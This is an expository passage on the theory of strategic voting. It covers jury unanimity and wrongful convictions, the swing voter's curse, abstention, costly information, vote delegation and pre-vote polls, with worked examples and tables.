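Under informative voting in Example 2, A wins in both states. Contingent voters could correct this if a quarter of them agreed always to vote R, which would lower A's expected share to 0.6 in state H and 0.45 in state L. But a group smaller than a sixth of the electorate can't bring A's share in state L below one half. If groups can't exceed 10%, informative voting passes the test at a tiny margin in a large electorate, and the electorate keeps accepting every candidate. Limiting the size of groups thus protects bad profiles as well as good ones.

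A sixth of a 30-person department is five people, who could agree on a plan in one conversation. A sixth of an electorate of 60 million is ten million people, and only something like a party or a national campaign could organise them. It would also have to motivate them, because a voter who ignores tiny gains has no reason either to follow the plan or to abandon it when her vote would almost certainly not affect whether it succeeds.

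## Unanimity rules and mistaken convictions

Many lawmakers require a unanimous jury for a criminal conviction because they would rather free a guilty defendant than imprison an innocent one. If jurors voted according to their own signals, the rule would serve that purpose. With twelve jurors whose independent signals are each right with probability 0.8, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, the jury would convict an innocent defendant about four times in a billion, though it would also free 93% of guilty defendants.

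Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that when jurors vote strategically, a unanimity rule can convict more innocent people than a majority rule. In their model, state H is guilt, state L is innocence, and option A is conviction, which needs every vote. Otherwise the defendant is acquitted. The jurors are all contingent and share the same conviction standard, a cut-off for the probability of guilt. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use equal priors, signals of accuracy 0.8 and a standard of one half.

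### Why a juror votes guilty on evidence of innocence

A juror who has seen l, the signal of innocence, affects the verdict only if the other eleven all vote guilty. If they are following their signals, they have all seen h, and eleven h signals against one l put the odds of guilt at about a million to one, so she should vote guilty.

But if every juror with an l reasoned this way, all twelve would always vote guilty. Their votes would then tell her nothing, and she should go back to following her own signal. In the symmetric equilibrium, jurors vote guilty after h and vote guilty with some probability b after l. Each juror then votes guilty with probability 0.8 + 0.2b if the defendant is guilty and 0.2 + 0.8b if not. A juror with an l randomizes only if her odds of guilt are exactly 1 when the other n − 1 jurors all vote guilty:

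(1/4) × ((0.8 + 0.2b) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8b))^(n − 1) = 1.

The other guilty votes must together multiply the odds of guilt by exactly 4 to cancel her one signal, whatever the size of the jury. In a jury of three, each of the two other votes multiplies the odds by 2. In a jury of twelve, each multiplies them by only 1.13, so most jurors with an l must be voting guilty. In a jury of n, each other vote multiplies the odds by r = 4^(1/(n − 1)), and a juror with an l votes guilty with probability b = (0.8 − 0.2r) ÷ (0.8r − 0.2).

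| Jurors | Chance of voting guilty after l | Chance of convicting an innocent defendant | Chance of acquitting a guilty one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 7.9% | 37.0% |
| 6 | 0.63 | 11.9% | 37.2% |
| 12 | 0.81 | 13.9% | 37.2% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| Limit | 1 | 15.7% | 37.0% |

The limit follows from the expected number of votes to acquit. In a large jury, b = 1 − d for some small d. The ratio in the equation is then about 1 + 0.6d, and its (n − 1)th power equals 4 only if n × d is close to ln 4 ÷ 0.6, or 2.31. The expected number of votes to acquit is therefore 0.2 × 2.31 = 0.46 if the defendant is guilty and 0.8 × 2.31 = 1.85 if innocent. The jury convicts if nobody votes to acquit, which has probability exp(−0.46) = 0.63 for a guilty defendant and exp(−1.85) = 0.16 for an innocent one.

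Let K = (q ÷ (1 − q)) × (p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy of each juror's signal and q is the conviction standard. As the jury grows, the probability of convicting an innocent defendant approaches K^(−p/(2p − 1)), and the probability of convicting a guilty one approaches K^(−(1 − p)/(2p − 1)). When p = 0.8, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 raises K from 4 to 36. The jury then convicts 0.8% of innocent defendants and acquits 70% of guilty ones.

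With the standard at one half, fidelity falls from 0.80 for a single juror to 0.74 for a very large jury. McLennan's argument doesn't imply a better result, because no way of voting does well under unanimity. Twelve jurors do best when one or two follow their signals and the others always vote guilty, and even then their fidelity is only 0.80, the same as a single juror's.

Under unanimity, subjects in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* often voted to convict despite receiving an innocent signal, although their group verdicts departed from the theory.

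### Rules just short of unanimity

The probabilities of both kinds of mistake approach zero as the jury grows if conviction needs any fixed share of the votes below 100%. Suppose it needs 90 votes out of 100. A juror's vote matters only when 89 of the others vote guilty and ten vote to acquit. Only jurors with an l vote to acquit, so each of those ten votes divides the odds of guilt by 4. If she has an l herself, that divides the odds by 4 again. She is then undecided only if the 89 guilty votes together multiply the odds by 4^11, about four million. This requires jurors with an l to vote to acquit fairly often, so b is 0.75, compared with 0.98 under unanimity. The jury convicts about 0.6% of innocent defendants and acquits about 1.1% of guilty ones.

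Under a 90% rule, a pivotal juror must weigh more acquitting votes as the jury grows, so the guilty votes together have to provide more evidence. Under unanimity there are no acquitting votes to weigh, so the evidence in the verdict stays the same. A rule that allows a fixed number of dissenters has a similar defect. If it allows one, then as the jury grows, the share of innocent defendants convicted approaches 12% and the share of guilty defendants acquitted approaches 24%.

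With twelve jurors, each step towards unanimity makes both mistakes more common.

| Votes needed out of 12 | Chance of voting guilty after l | Chance of convicting an innocent defendant | Chance of acquitting a guilty one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 4.9% | 13.7% |
| 11 | 0.63 | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| 12 | 0.81 | 13.9% | 37.2% |

### Hung juries

Feddersen and Pesendorfer count a split jury as an acquittal, but most American courts do not. According to Povilonis (2026), 49 states require a unanimous jury both to convict and to acquit in serious criminal cases, and any other vote results in a hung jury. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 1997, published in 2000) adds the possibility of a mistrial to the model. Coughlan finds general conditions under which sincere voting is a Nash equilibrium, and shows that unanimity then leads to fewer mistakes than any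 other rule.

When a split vote leads to a mistrial, a juror's vote matters in two situations: when the other eleven all vote guilty and when they all vote to acquit. Suppose the others follow their signals and a juror has seen l. The others are then about four times as likely to agree on acquittal as on conviction. If she votes guilty, she avoids a mistrial in the less likely case and causes one in the more likely case. So if she wants to avoid mistrials, she should vote to acquit. She should do the same even if she doesn't mind them, because the verdict of a new jury that eventually agrees will be more reliable than a conviction based on eleven h signals and one l.

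In this example, honest jurors reach the wrong verdict less than once in ten million cases. But twelve jurors with independent signals agree only 6.9% of the time, so an average case would take about 15 trials. With six jurors it would take about four.

Whether jurors vote honestly also depends on the prior and on what follows a hung jury. If the prior probability of guilt is 0.9, a juror with an l signal expects the others to agree on conviction more often than on acquittal, so even a slight preference for avoiding mistrials leads her to vote guilty. If prosecutors never retry a case after a hung jury, a mistrial amounts to an acquittal, and the original result holds again.

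### A straw poll before the vote

Real jurors also talk, so Coughlan's other change to the model is to add a non-binding straw poll before the real vote. If all jurors would want the same verdict on the same evidence, each can safely report her signal. They then all know how many h signals there are and vote together, so the verdict is the same whether the rule requires seven votes or twelve.

Jurors don't need identical standards for this to work. With six h signals out of twelve, the probability of guilt is 0.5, and with seven it is 0.94. Jurors whose standards all lie between these two probabilities agree on the verdict for every possible set of signals. But with signals of accuracy 0.6, seven h signals give a probability of only 0.69, so the range of compatible standards is much narrower.

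Suppose one juror has a standard of 0.95 and the others have a standard of 0.6. With exactly seven h signals, the others want to convict and the strict juror blocks them. A lenient juror who saw l should claim to have seen h, because her lie changes the verdict only when it raises the reported count from seven to eight, and in that case she wants a conviction. If the strict juror expects such lies, the strict juror can't take the poll at face value.

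Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, point to another limit of straw polls. One poll is enough to share jurors' signals if only two signals are possible, and several are enough if there are finitely many. But a juror's impression of a long trial can vary by any degree, and a show of hands can't convey it fully.

### How strong evidence of innocence can be

Duggan and Martinelli replace the two signals with a continuous score, where a higher score is stronger evidence of guilt. In equilibrium, each juror votes guilty if her score is above a cutoff, and the cutoff falls as the number of votes needed for conviction rises. Jurors don't randomize unless their score is exactly at the cutoff, which removes an awkward feature of the two-signal model.

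In one of their examples, the scores follow an exponential distribution, and the average score is four times as high for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. Under unanimity, the jury convicts 15.7% of innocent defendants and acquits 37.0% of guilty ones. The two-signal model approaches these same error rates as the jury grows, but here they hold exactly for every jury size, so twelve jurors do no better than one.

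The two examples give the same numbers because the strongest evidence of innocence is equally strong in both. An l signal is four times as likely if the defendant is innocent as if the defendant is guilty, and so is an exponential score close to zero. In a large jury, the cutoff is so low that only jurors with nearly the strongest evidence of innocence vote to acquit, so the error rates approach limits that depend only on this ratio. If the strongest evidence were nine times as likely for an innocent defendant, a very large jury would convict 8% of the innocent and acquit 24% of the guilty. If it were 99 times as likely, the figures would be 1% and 5%.

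Duggan and Martinelli proved in 1998 that mistakes under unanimity persist when the evidence is bounded in this way, but vanish under any rule that needs a fixed share below 100%. Their published version, from 2001, shows that unanimity works in very large juries exactly when jurors can receive arbitrarily strong evidence of innocence. For example, one juror who notices that the defendant was in hospital on the day of the crime can then save an innocent person, and a large enough jury will almost certainly contain such a juror.

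How much this reduces mistaken convictions under unanimity depends on the size of the jury. Suppose the scores are normal with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 1 for guilty defendants and 0 for innocent ones. Such scores can give arbitrarily strong evidence of innocence, yet a jury of twelve still convicts one in seven innocent defendants.

| Signals | 1 juror | 12 jurors | 1,000 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
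| Two signals | 20% / 20% | 13.9% / 37.2% | 15.7% / 37.0% |
| Exponential scores | 15.7% / 37.0% | 15.7% / 37.0% | 15.7% / 37.0% |
| Normal scores | 31% / 31% | 14% / 22% | 3.6% / 10% |

*Each cell gives the chance of convicting an innocent defendant, then the chance of acquitting a guilty one, under unanimity.*

Duggan and Martinelli also compare rules for a jury of fixed size. In the two-signal model, a person convicted under unanimity is more likely to be innocent than one convicted under a majority or supermajority rule. With twelve jurors, 18% of those convicted by a unanimous jury are innocent, compared with 5% when ten votes are enough. With exponential scores, too, a person convicted under unanimity is more likely to be innocent than one convicted under any other rule. This does not hold for all signals, and in a revision Duggan and Martinelli (1999) gave an example in which the comparison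 is reversed.

### When a larger jury is more accurate

*Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, from July 2026, explains for juries of every size why extra jurors help with normal scores but not with the others in the table. A verdict that needs k votes depends only on the kth-highest score, so that verdict is what the juror with that score would choose if she knew her rank. Under unanimity, she is the juror with the lowest score.

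One jury counts as more accurate than another if, for any given rate of convicting the innocent, it acquits fewer of the guilty. Under unanimity the test for this is short. A jury of n convicts with probability s^n, where s is the chance that a single juror's score is above the cutoff. Take the logarithm of s for an innocent defendant and divide it by the logarithm of s for a guilty one. Then

chance of convicting the innocent = (chance of convicting the guilty)^ratio.

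With exponential scores the ratio is always 4, and 0.63^4 is the familiar 0.157. A higher ratio means a more accurate jury. A larger jury must use a lower cutoff to keep convicting the guilty at the same rate, so adding jurors improves accuracy if and only if the ratio rises as the cutoff falls. Economists call this condition log-supermodularity of the cumulative hazard.

With two signals, the ratio falls from 7.2 towards 4 as the jury grows, so a larger jury is less accurate. With normally distributed scores, it rises from 3.2 for one juror to 7.7 for twelve and 33 for a thousand. The same condition gives the answer for other rules if each added juror raises the number of votes needed by one. If the number needed stays fixed, the corresponding condition concerns the chance that a score is below the cutoff.

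Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen also report in a companion paper that the bad outcome under unanimity depends on unstable equilibria. In the two-signal model, a change in one juror's voting could unravel the symmetric equilibrium. If she starts voting guilty more often after l, her guilty vote becomes weaker evidence, so the other jurors have reason to vote to acquit more often after l. That makes their guilty votes stronger evidence, which gives her more reason to vote guilty.

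The jurors could end up in another equilibrium, where two of them follow their signals and ten always vote guilty. They would then convict only 4% of innocent defendants instead of 14%, but still acquit 36% of guilty ones. Instability is therefore a good reason to doubt the high rate of wrongful convictions, but in this model it doesn't make unanimity a good way to pool evidence.

### Replacing unanimity

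Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, propose a majority rule with a veto to keep each member's power to block a decision without losing members' private evidence. Each member can consent, dissent or veto, and a proposal passes if a majority consents and nobody vetoes. A member with mildly unfavourable evidence can register it by dissenting, without vetoing the proposal.

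In Bouton and colleagues' example, three members vote on a reform, and each has a signal that is right two times in three. Under unanimity, fidelity is 0.65. Under the veto rule, members with a favourable signal consent and those with an unfavourable one dissent, and fidelity is 0.74, the highest possible with three such signals. Bouton and colleagues describe unanimity as making the right decision about 88% of the time, which is the ratio of 0.65 to 0.74. For the jury of twelve, the veto rule would give the same error rates as the seven-vote rule, 0.4% and 1.9%, as long as every juror is contingent.

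An unfriendly member blocks the reform under either rule, by using her veto under this one or by voting against it under unanimity. The two rules can therefore give different results only when there are no unfriendly members. Contingent members gain from replacing unanimity with this rule and unfriendly members lose nothing, so the change should meet little resistance.

The veto rule has a second equilibrium that is no better than unanimity. If members with unfavourable evidence only ever consent or veto, a proposal that nobody vetoes has everyone's consent. A single dissent wouldn't stop it, so nobody has a reason to start dissenting. Bouton and colleagues consider this equilibrium less credible, and in a summary for the World Economic Forum (2015) they reported strong laboratory support for the rule. The veto rule also loses its advantage over unanimity when a single unfavourable signal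 outweighs favourable signals from everyone else, because a member who receives it should veto.

They recommend the rule mainly for international organisations such as NATO and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, where members need a veto and may not speak frankly before a vote. The United Nations Security Council already uses a similar rule. Their argument applies to criminal trials only if a hung jury counts as an acquittal, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer assumed.

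The veto rule doesn't address jurors who are more eager to convict than the law intends. Kattwinkel and Winter (2024), in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, look for the best procedure in that case, without restricting themselves to voting. The best procedure is still a vote, but an unusual one in which the court convicts only if the number of guilty votes falls between a lower and an upper limit. An eager juror with an l signal who votes guilty then risks pushing the count past the upper limit and freeing someone who is almost certainly guilty, so she has a reason to vote honestly.

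## Abstention, unequal knowledge and the cost of learning

In most of the models so far, every voter must choose A or R, and all voters have evidence of the same quality. Real voters can leave a question blank, and some know far more than others. In the 1994 Illinois elections, about 3.1 million people voted for governor and 2.1 million voted on an amendment to the state constitution, even though the amendment was listed first on the ballot. Nearly a million people skipped it when they were already in the polling booth and one more vote would have taken almost no effort. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) explains this kind of abstention by what voters know.

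### The swing voter's curse

Suppose three contingent members of a department vote on a candidate by simple majority, with a coin toss to settle ties. One has worked with the candidate and knows whether the candidate is good or poor. The other two have read only the CV, which makes them 90% sure that the candidate is poor.

| What the two uninformed members do | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Both vote R | 0.90 |
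| Each tosses a coin between A and R | 0.75 |
| One votes R and the other abstains | 0.95 |
| Both abstain | 1 |

If one uninformed member abstains, the other can only do harm by voting, even though she is 90% sure that R is right. The only other vote comes from someone who knows the answer, so voting the same way changes nothing, and voting the other way turns a right decision into a coin toss.

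Feddersen and Pesendorfer give a similar example in which nobody knows how many voters are informed, only that at least one is. If all the uninformed voters vote R, one of them can change the result only if somebody has voted A. Only informed voters do that, and only in state H, so the uninformed voter should vote A. But if all the uninformed voters voted A, each would want to vote R by the same argument. Abstaining solves the problem because it leaves the decision to voters who know which option is better.

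Any voter who has allowed for ties and expects to do equally well by voting A or R does strictly better by abstaining. Informed voters all back the right option, so it is more often one vote ahead than one vote behind. An extra vote for the wrong option is therefore more likely to change the result than an extra vote for the right one. This is called the swing voter's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has overestimated the prize's value. Fey and Kim (2000), in a comment on *The Swing Voter's Curse*, corrected an error that Bahar Leventoglu had found in the published proof, so the result stands.

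### Voting against the partisan lead

Uninformed voters sometimes have to vote, rather than abstain, to let informed voters decide. Suppose two friendly members join the department. If both uninformed members abstain, A wins by at least two votes to one whatever the informed member does. If both vote R, they cancel the friendly votes and the informed member decides again. They should do this even if the CV has made them 90% sure that the candidate is good.

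In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's illustration of a large electorate, 36% of voters are friendly, 28% are unfriendly and 36% are contingent. A tenth of the contingent voters, or 3.6% of the electorate, know the state. The table shows the percentage of the electorate that votes for each option.

| Uninformed contingent voters | A and R in state H | A and R in state L | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All abstain | 39.6 and 28.0 | 36.0 and 31.6 | A in both states |
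| A quarter vote R, the rest abstain | 39.6 and 36.0 | 36.0 and 39.6 | the right option |
| All vote R | 39.6 and 60.4 | 36.0 and 64.0 | R in both states |

Strategic voters end up in the middle row. If all the uninformed voters abstained, the race would be much closer in state L than in state H, so a tie would suggest state L and an uninformed voter would want to vote R. If too many of them voted R, a tie would suggest state H. These incentives balance when the uninformed cast just enough R votes to offset the friendly lead of 8 points. The other uninformed voters, 24% of the electorate, abstain. The prior hardly matters in a large electorate, so uninformed voters may vote for an option they think is probably worse.

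If the partisan gap is larger than the number of uninformed contingent voters, they all vote against the side with more partisans. In a large electorate, the right option still wins as long as the contingent voters, informed and uninformed together, outnumber the gap.

In this account, informing more voters reduces abstention and widens the winner's margin, so turnout can rise even as each voter becomes less likely to decide the election. In the usual account, people vote when the race is close enough to justify the trouble. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) reports turnout and margins close to the first account's predictions. However, Kim and Fey (2005) show that the election can fail to select the better option when voters have opposite preferences.

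### When everyone knows a little

In *Aggregating Information by Voting*, McMurray (2013) shows that some citizens abstain even when everyone has some evidence and nobody is certain. The two states are equally likely, everyone wants the right option to win, and each citizen knows the probability that her signal is correct, which lies between 0.5 and 1. In equilibrium, she follows her signal if this probability is above some threshold and abstains if it is below.

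Suppose accuracy is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. If everyone voted, average accuracy would be 0.75, and anyone below about 0.63 would do better to abstain. When they abstain, the average accuracy of the remaining voters rises, which raises the threshold for voting, and this repeats until the threshold settles at 0.71. At that point 59% of a large electorate votes, and the average voter is right with probability 0.85, or odds of 5.8 to 1.

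These odds also explain why the threshold stops there. In a large electorate the right option is 5.8 times as likely to be one vote ahead as one vote behind, and a tie is √5.8, or 2.4, times as likely as the right option being one behind. One more vote for the right option matters in a tie or when that option is one behind, which gives a total weight of 2.4 + 1 = 3.4. A vote for the wrong option matters in a tie or when the right option is one ahead, which gives 2.4 + 5.8 = 8.2. The wrong vote is therefore 2.4 times as likely to change the result, and a citizen should vote only if her own odds of being right exceed 2.4 to 1, which is an accuracy of 0.71. In general,

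odds that the marginal voter is right = √(odds that the average voter is right).

This formula does not depend on the size of the electorate, because the ratio between the probabilities of a one-vote lead and a one-vote deficit stays the same however many people vote. Many people therefore still vote in an electorate of millions, even though a good judge there would have thousands of better-informed fellow citizens. The marginal voter here is less accurate than the average of 0.75. If a fifth of the electorate were infallible, the threshold would rise only to 0.75, and half of the others would still vote.

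McMurray proves that some equilibrium of this kind gives the highest fidelity any way of voting can achieve when each ballot counts once. Compelling everyone to vote lowers fidelity, and so does discouraging the least informed of those who would have voted. In the example, the chance of a wrong result in a large electorate shrinks roughly like exp(−0.17N) with abstention and exp(−0.13N) without it, so allowing abstention reduces errors about as much as adding 28% more voters.

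Abstention can help an electorate choose the better option even though it discards some evidence. A ballot records which option a citizen prefers but not how sure she is, so a guess counts as much as expert knowledge. When poorly informed citizens abstain, the vote count reflects that difference in knowledge.

Turnout is therefore a poor measure of how well an electorate decides. Teaching a non-voter enough that she starts voting raises turnout, while teaching people who already vote can lower it by making less informed voters more willing to abstain. Both make the electorate more likely to choose the better option.

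### How the right to abstain restores sincere voting

Even equally well-informed voters can gain from abstention if the two signals differ in strength. In *Voluntary voting*, Krishna and Morgan (2012) study voters with identical payoffs whose preferred option depends on the state. Their signals are right more than half the time in each state, but more often in one state than in the other. In Example 1, voters see h 90% of the time in state H and l 60% of the time in state L. Under compulsory voting, it isn't an equilibrium for everyone to vote according to their signal, and in a large electorate voters who see h vote against it about 23% of the time.

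Those voters would rather abstain. When voting is free and voluntary, everybody with an l votes R, some of those with an h vote A, and the rest of those with an h stay out. Nobody votes against her signal, and Krishna and Morgan prove that this is true of every equilibrium, whatever the expected size of the electorate. In a large electorate a tie must again be about equally likely in the two states, which fixes the share of h voters who take part:

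√(share) = (√(chance of l in H) + √(chance of l in L)) ÷ (√(chance of h in H) + √(chance of h in L)).

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those with an h who vote | 48% | 42% |
| A and R in state H, % of the electorate | 42.8 and 10.0 | 33.5 and 20.0 |
| A and R in state L, % of the electorate | 19.0 and 60.0 | 25.1 and 40.0 |

Example 2 falls outside their assumptions because most voters are misled in state L, but the same strategy is still an equilibrium and the right option wins in both states. If all the interviewers followed their signals, they would accept every candidate, but they choose well when enough of the charmed ones abstain.

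Voluntary voting is also more accurate. With the signals of Example 1, Krishna and Morgan find that it raises a committee's chance of deciding correctly by about 3% when the committee has 5 to 15 members. They point out that tenure committees often require a majority of those present, which makes an abstention count as a vote for R and removes this advantage.

The case for voluntary voting depends on voters having common interests. Krishna and Morgan set aside the arguments that high turnout makes a government more legitimate and gives poorer citizens a greater voice.

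### When voting takes time and trouble

When voting is costly, a citizen weighs the cost against her tiny chance of changing the result. Krishna and Morgan give each citizen a private cost of voting, which is unrelated to her signal and can be as low as zero. Citizens vote if their cost is below a cut-off. As the electorate grows, the cut-off and the turnout rate both fall towards zero, but the expected number of voters grows without limit and fidelity approaches 1.

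The following example illustrates how slowly the number grows. Suppose signals are right with probability 0.8 in both states, the right result is worth 1 to everyone, and costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the other votes are tied, a voter raises the chance of the right result from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.3. If her option is one vote behind, her signal and the extra signal on the other side cancel out, so she gains nothing by forcing a tie. The cost cut-off is therefore 0.3 times the chance of a tie.

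| Expected electorate | Expected number of voters | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 10 | 0.976 |
| 36,000 | 20 | 0.998 |
| 5.6 million | 40 | almost 1 |

The result is useful as a point about information, because forty independent judges of this quality are enough to decide for 5.6 million people. It is absurd as a description of any real election, and people evidently have other reasons to vote. The result also needs some citizens whose cost of voting is near zero. If everybody's cost were above some fixed amount, the number of voters would stop growing as the electorate grew. Krishna and Morgan would then make voting easier instead of compulsory, because compulsion imposes the cost on everyone.

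### Paying for information

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs argued that voters have little reason to study politics, since one vote rarely changes the result. If everyone reasons this way, the election may not reflect anyone's considered view. Martinelli (2006), in *Would rational voters acquire costly information?*, agrees that each voter will learn very little but shows that the electorate may still choose well.

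In the model, a contingent voter chooses how much to learn before she votes. With effort x, her signal is right with probability 0.5 + x, at a cost that rises with x. She learns until the cost of a little more accuracy equals her chance of breaking a tie times the value to her of the right result. When accuracy is close to one half, the chance of a tie among N voters is about 0.8 ÷ √N.

Whether the electorate chooses well depends on the cost of learning a little. If the cost per unit of accuracy stays above zero even for the smallest amount of learning, then in a large enough electorate nobody learns anything and fidelity is one half. At a cost of 0.1 per unit, for a result worth 1, this happens with 65 or more voters.

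If the marginal cost of accuracy starts at zero, every voter learns something, and the fidelity of a large electorate depends on how fast the marginal cost rises. Suppose accuracy of x above one half costs x³. The marginal cost is then 3x², so x² shrinks like 1/√N and x shrinks like 1/N^(1/4). That is slower than the 1/√N borderline for the excess vote share, so fidelity approaches 1. If the cost is x², x shrinks at the borderline rate, and fidelity settles between one half and 1. If the cost is x^1.5, x shrinks like 1/N, and fidelity falls to one half, the same as a coin toss.

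| Cost of accuracy 0.5 + x | Accuracy of each of 1,001 voters | Fidelity, 101 voters | Fidelity, 1,001 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 0.532 | 0.953 | 0.980 | 1 |
| x² | 0.510 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0.741 |
| x^1.5 | 0.5003 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.5 |

*All voters are contingent, and the right result is worth 1 to each.*

In the first two rows, a single person deciding alone would find it worthwhile to learn the state for certain. With a cost of x², a thousand voters therefore do much worse than one, because each relies on the others to learn. In the borderline case, fidelity rises with the importance of the election and with the share of contingent voters.

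Martinelli thinks the favourable condition is reasonable, because people pick up political news in daily life and need only give it a little attention. If some of that information is free, fidelity approaches 1 whatever the rest costs. This argument depends on the free news being independent across voters, as the model assumes.

### Voters who misjudge their influence

Voters may overestimate their chance of deciding an election, and this can affect who wins. In *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, Meir and Ghalme (2025) assume that each voter estimates her influence from the expected turnout and margin, and votes if that estimate exceeds her cost of voting. Those who vote always back the option they favour, and the better option is defined as the one more people favour.

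In an electorate like the one in their example, A has 60% support and R has 40%. All of R's supporters and a sixth of A's have no voting cost and always vote, while the rest of A's supporters have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If people in a large electorate think their votes have no influence, only those with no cost vote, and R wins by 40 to 10. This happens whenever perceived influence falls to zero as the electorate grows, even in an expected tie, as the true probability of casting a decisive vote does. Low turnout was harmless in Krishna and Morgan's model because costs were unrelated to signals, whereas here the people who always vote mostly favour the wrong side.

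Now suppose people feel influential when they expect a tie, however many others vote, but feel powerless in a large electorate if either side has a clear lead. A and R tie when everyone with a cost up to 0.6 votes. There is then a stable equilibrium with a cut-off slightly above 0.6 and A slightly ahead. If more people voted, A's lead would grow, and some would feel less influential and drop out again.

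As the electorate grows, this cut-off approaches 0.6 and the expected margin shrinks towards zero. As before, the result depends on how fast the margin shrinks relative to 1/√N. If it shrinks more slowly, A wins with probability approaching 1, a result Meir and Ghalme call a jury theorem. If it shrinks faster, the election approaches a coin toss.

Meir and Ghalme work this out for perceived influence equal to 1 ÷ (margin^α × turnout^β), up to a cap. The margin then shrinks like N^(−β/α), so A wins almost surely if α is above 2β, and the election becomes a coin toss if α is below 2β. They state these two cases the other way round, but this order follows from their formula for the margin. When β is large, perceived influence falls quickly as turnout grows, which keeps the race so tight that chance decides it. When α is large, perceived influence rises steeply as the margin narrows, so people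 keep voting even when A has a somewhat wider lead. With α = 1 and β = 1/2, where α equals 2β, a person with a cost of 0.6 is just willing to vote at a lead of 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations of the vote, so A wins with probability 0.952.

Concern for others can have the same effect. If voters estimate their influence correctly but value the result more in a larger electorate, that value must grow faster than √N to offset the falling chance of a tie and make A nearly certain to win. None of this addresses the swing voter's curse, because these voters never consider what a tie would imply about the options. Meir and Ghalme doubt that a greater sense of influence would help with the curse, since the curse comes from a voter's doubts about her own competence.

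### Handing one's vote to someone better informed

A voter who abstains makes every remaining vote count for slightly more. Delegating her vote would let her give that extra weight to a particular colleague. *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes* (Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues, 2023) studies this option. Under the system, known as liquid democracy, each person votes, abstains or delegates, and a delegate may pass the votes on again.

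Suppose one member of a five-person committee is right with probability 0.9 and the other four with probability 0.7. The best weight for a vote is the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, a result from the 1980s that Dhillon and colleagues build on. The expert's vote should therefore count 2.6 times as much as another member's.

| What the four colleagues do | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| All vote | 0.890 |
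| All abstain | 0.900 |
| One delegates to the expert, three vote | 0.910 |
| All delegate to the expert | 0.900 |

With two votes, the expert wins unless all three remaining colleagues vote against her. With three or more, she decides the outcome alone, and the others' evidence has no effect.

Dhillon and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium with delegation is at least as good as the best without it, for groups of any size. As in McLennan's argument for common interests, voters can still do everything they could do before, and the best combination of strategies available to them is an equilibrium. The result holds even when nobody knows who is well informed or who is a partisan, although some votes will then be delegated to the wrong people.

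Delegation also creates new bad equilibria. If the expert had a hundred colleagues instead of four, a direct vote would almost always be right, but if all hundred delegated to her, fidelity would be 0.9 and no colleague could improve it by taking back their own vote. Dhillon and colleagues cite an experiment in which people delegated too much and did worse than under simple majority voting. They also cite the German Pirate Party, where a few celebrities collected many votes.

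They also identify a case in which the good equilibrium is easy to find. If voters' types are known and at least one contingent voter is well enough informed, discarding strategies that are never better than some alternative leads to the best outcome after two rounds. Without delegation, this procedure doesn't determine how people should vote.

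## Polls, discussion and other procedures before the decision

In Example 2, abstention, randomizing and fixed R votes can each lead a single round of voting to the better option, but only if voters settle on roughly the right proportions. In *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, Han and colleagues look for an equilibrium that real voters could find for themselves, with a strategy that is deterministic, easy to work out, and the same for everyone with the same preferences.

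A single majority vote often has no such equilibrium. Suppose all voters are contingent with the same payoffs, and the signals are biased. If they all use the same deterministic strategy, it must be to always vote A, always vote R, follow the signal, or vote against it. In a large electorate like the one in Example 2, following the signals makes A win in both states and voting against them makes R win in both, so all four strategies give a fidelity of about 0.5. The whole electorate would gain by switching together to a better way of voting, so none of the four is an approximate strong equilibrium with a small margin.

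### A poll before the vote

Han and colleagues propose voting twice. After receiving their signals, everyone votes for A or R in a non-binding poll. The organisers announce how many votes A received, but not who cast them. Everyone then votes again, and a simple majority in this second vote decides the outcome.

Contingent voters can now combine two strategies that fail in a single vote. They vote informatively in the poll, then sincerely in the second vote, for the option that looks better given the announced count. With 101 contingent voters in Example 2, the count is the number of h signals, and everybody votes A if it is 72 or more. Fidelity is about 0.99, the same as for an observer who sees every signal. In a single vote, the same voters reach 0.51 when they follow their signals and 0.93 when they randomize in equilibrium.

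After an honest poll, a strategic voter votes sincerely in the second vote. In a single vote, a voter who imagines a tie learns something about the others' signals. After the poll she already knows how many voters saw h, so she learns nothing more by imagining a tie. Her report in the poll matters only if it would change which option the voters favor. If the others share her payoffs, she wants the count to be accurate in that case, so she reports honestly.

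When some voters are friendly, contingent voters subtract their votes from the count. The remaining A votes are h signals, and Bayes' rule gives the odds of H. These odds reach 1 when the poll count for A equals

cutoff = F + [ln(prior of L ÷ prior of H) + C × ln(chance of l in L ÷ chance of l in H)] ÷ ln[(chance of h in H × chance of l in L) ÷ (chance of l in H × chance of h in L)],

where F and C are the numbers of friendly and contingent voters and ln is the natural logarithm.

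Han and colleagues apply this to a community of 20 voting on a restrictive pandemic policy. Five voters are friendly, six unfriendly and nine contingent. The prior of H is 0.6, and the signals are those of Example 2. The cutoff is

5 + [ln(0.667) + 9 × ln(2)] ÷ ln(2.667) = 10.95,

so contingent voters accept if the poll shows at least 11 votes for A, which means that six of the nine saw h. The odds of H are then 1.5 × 1.333⁶ × 0.5³ = 1.05. With five h signals they would be 0.40.

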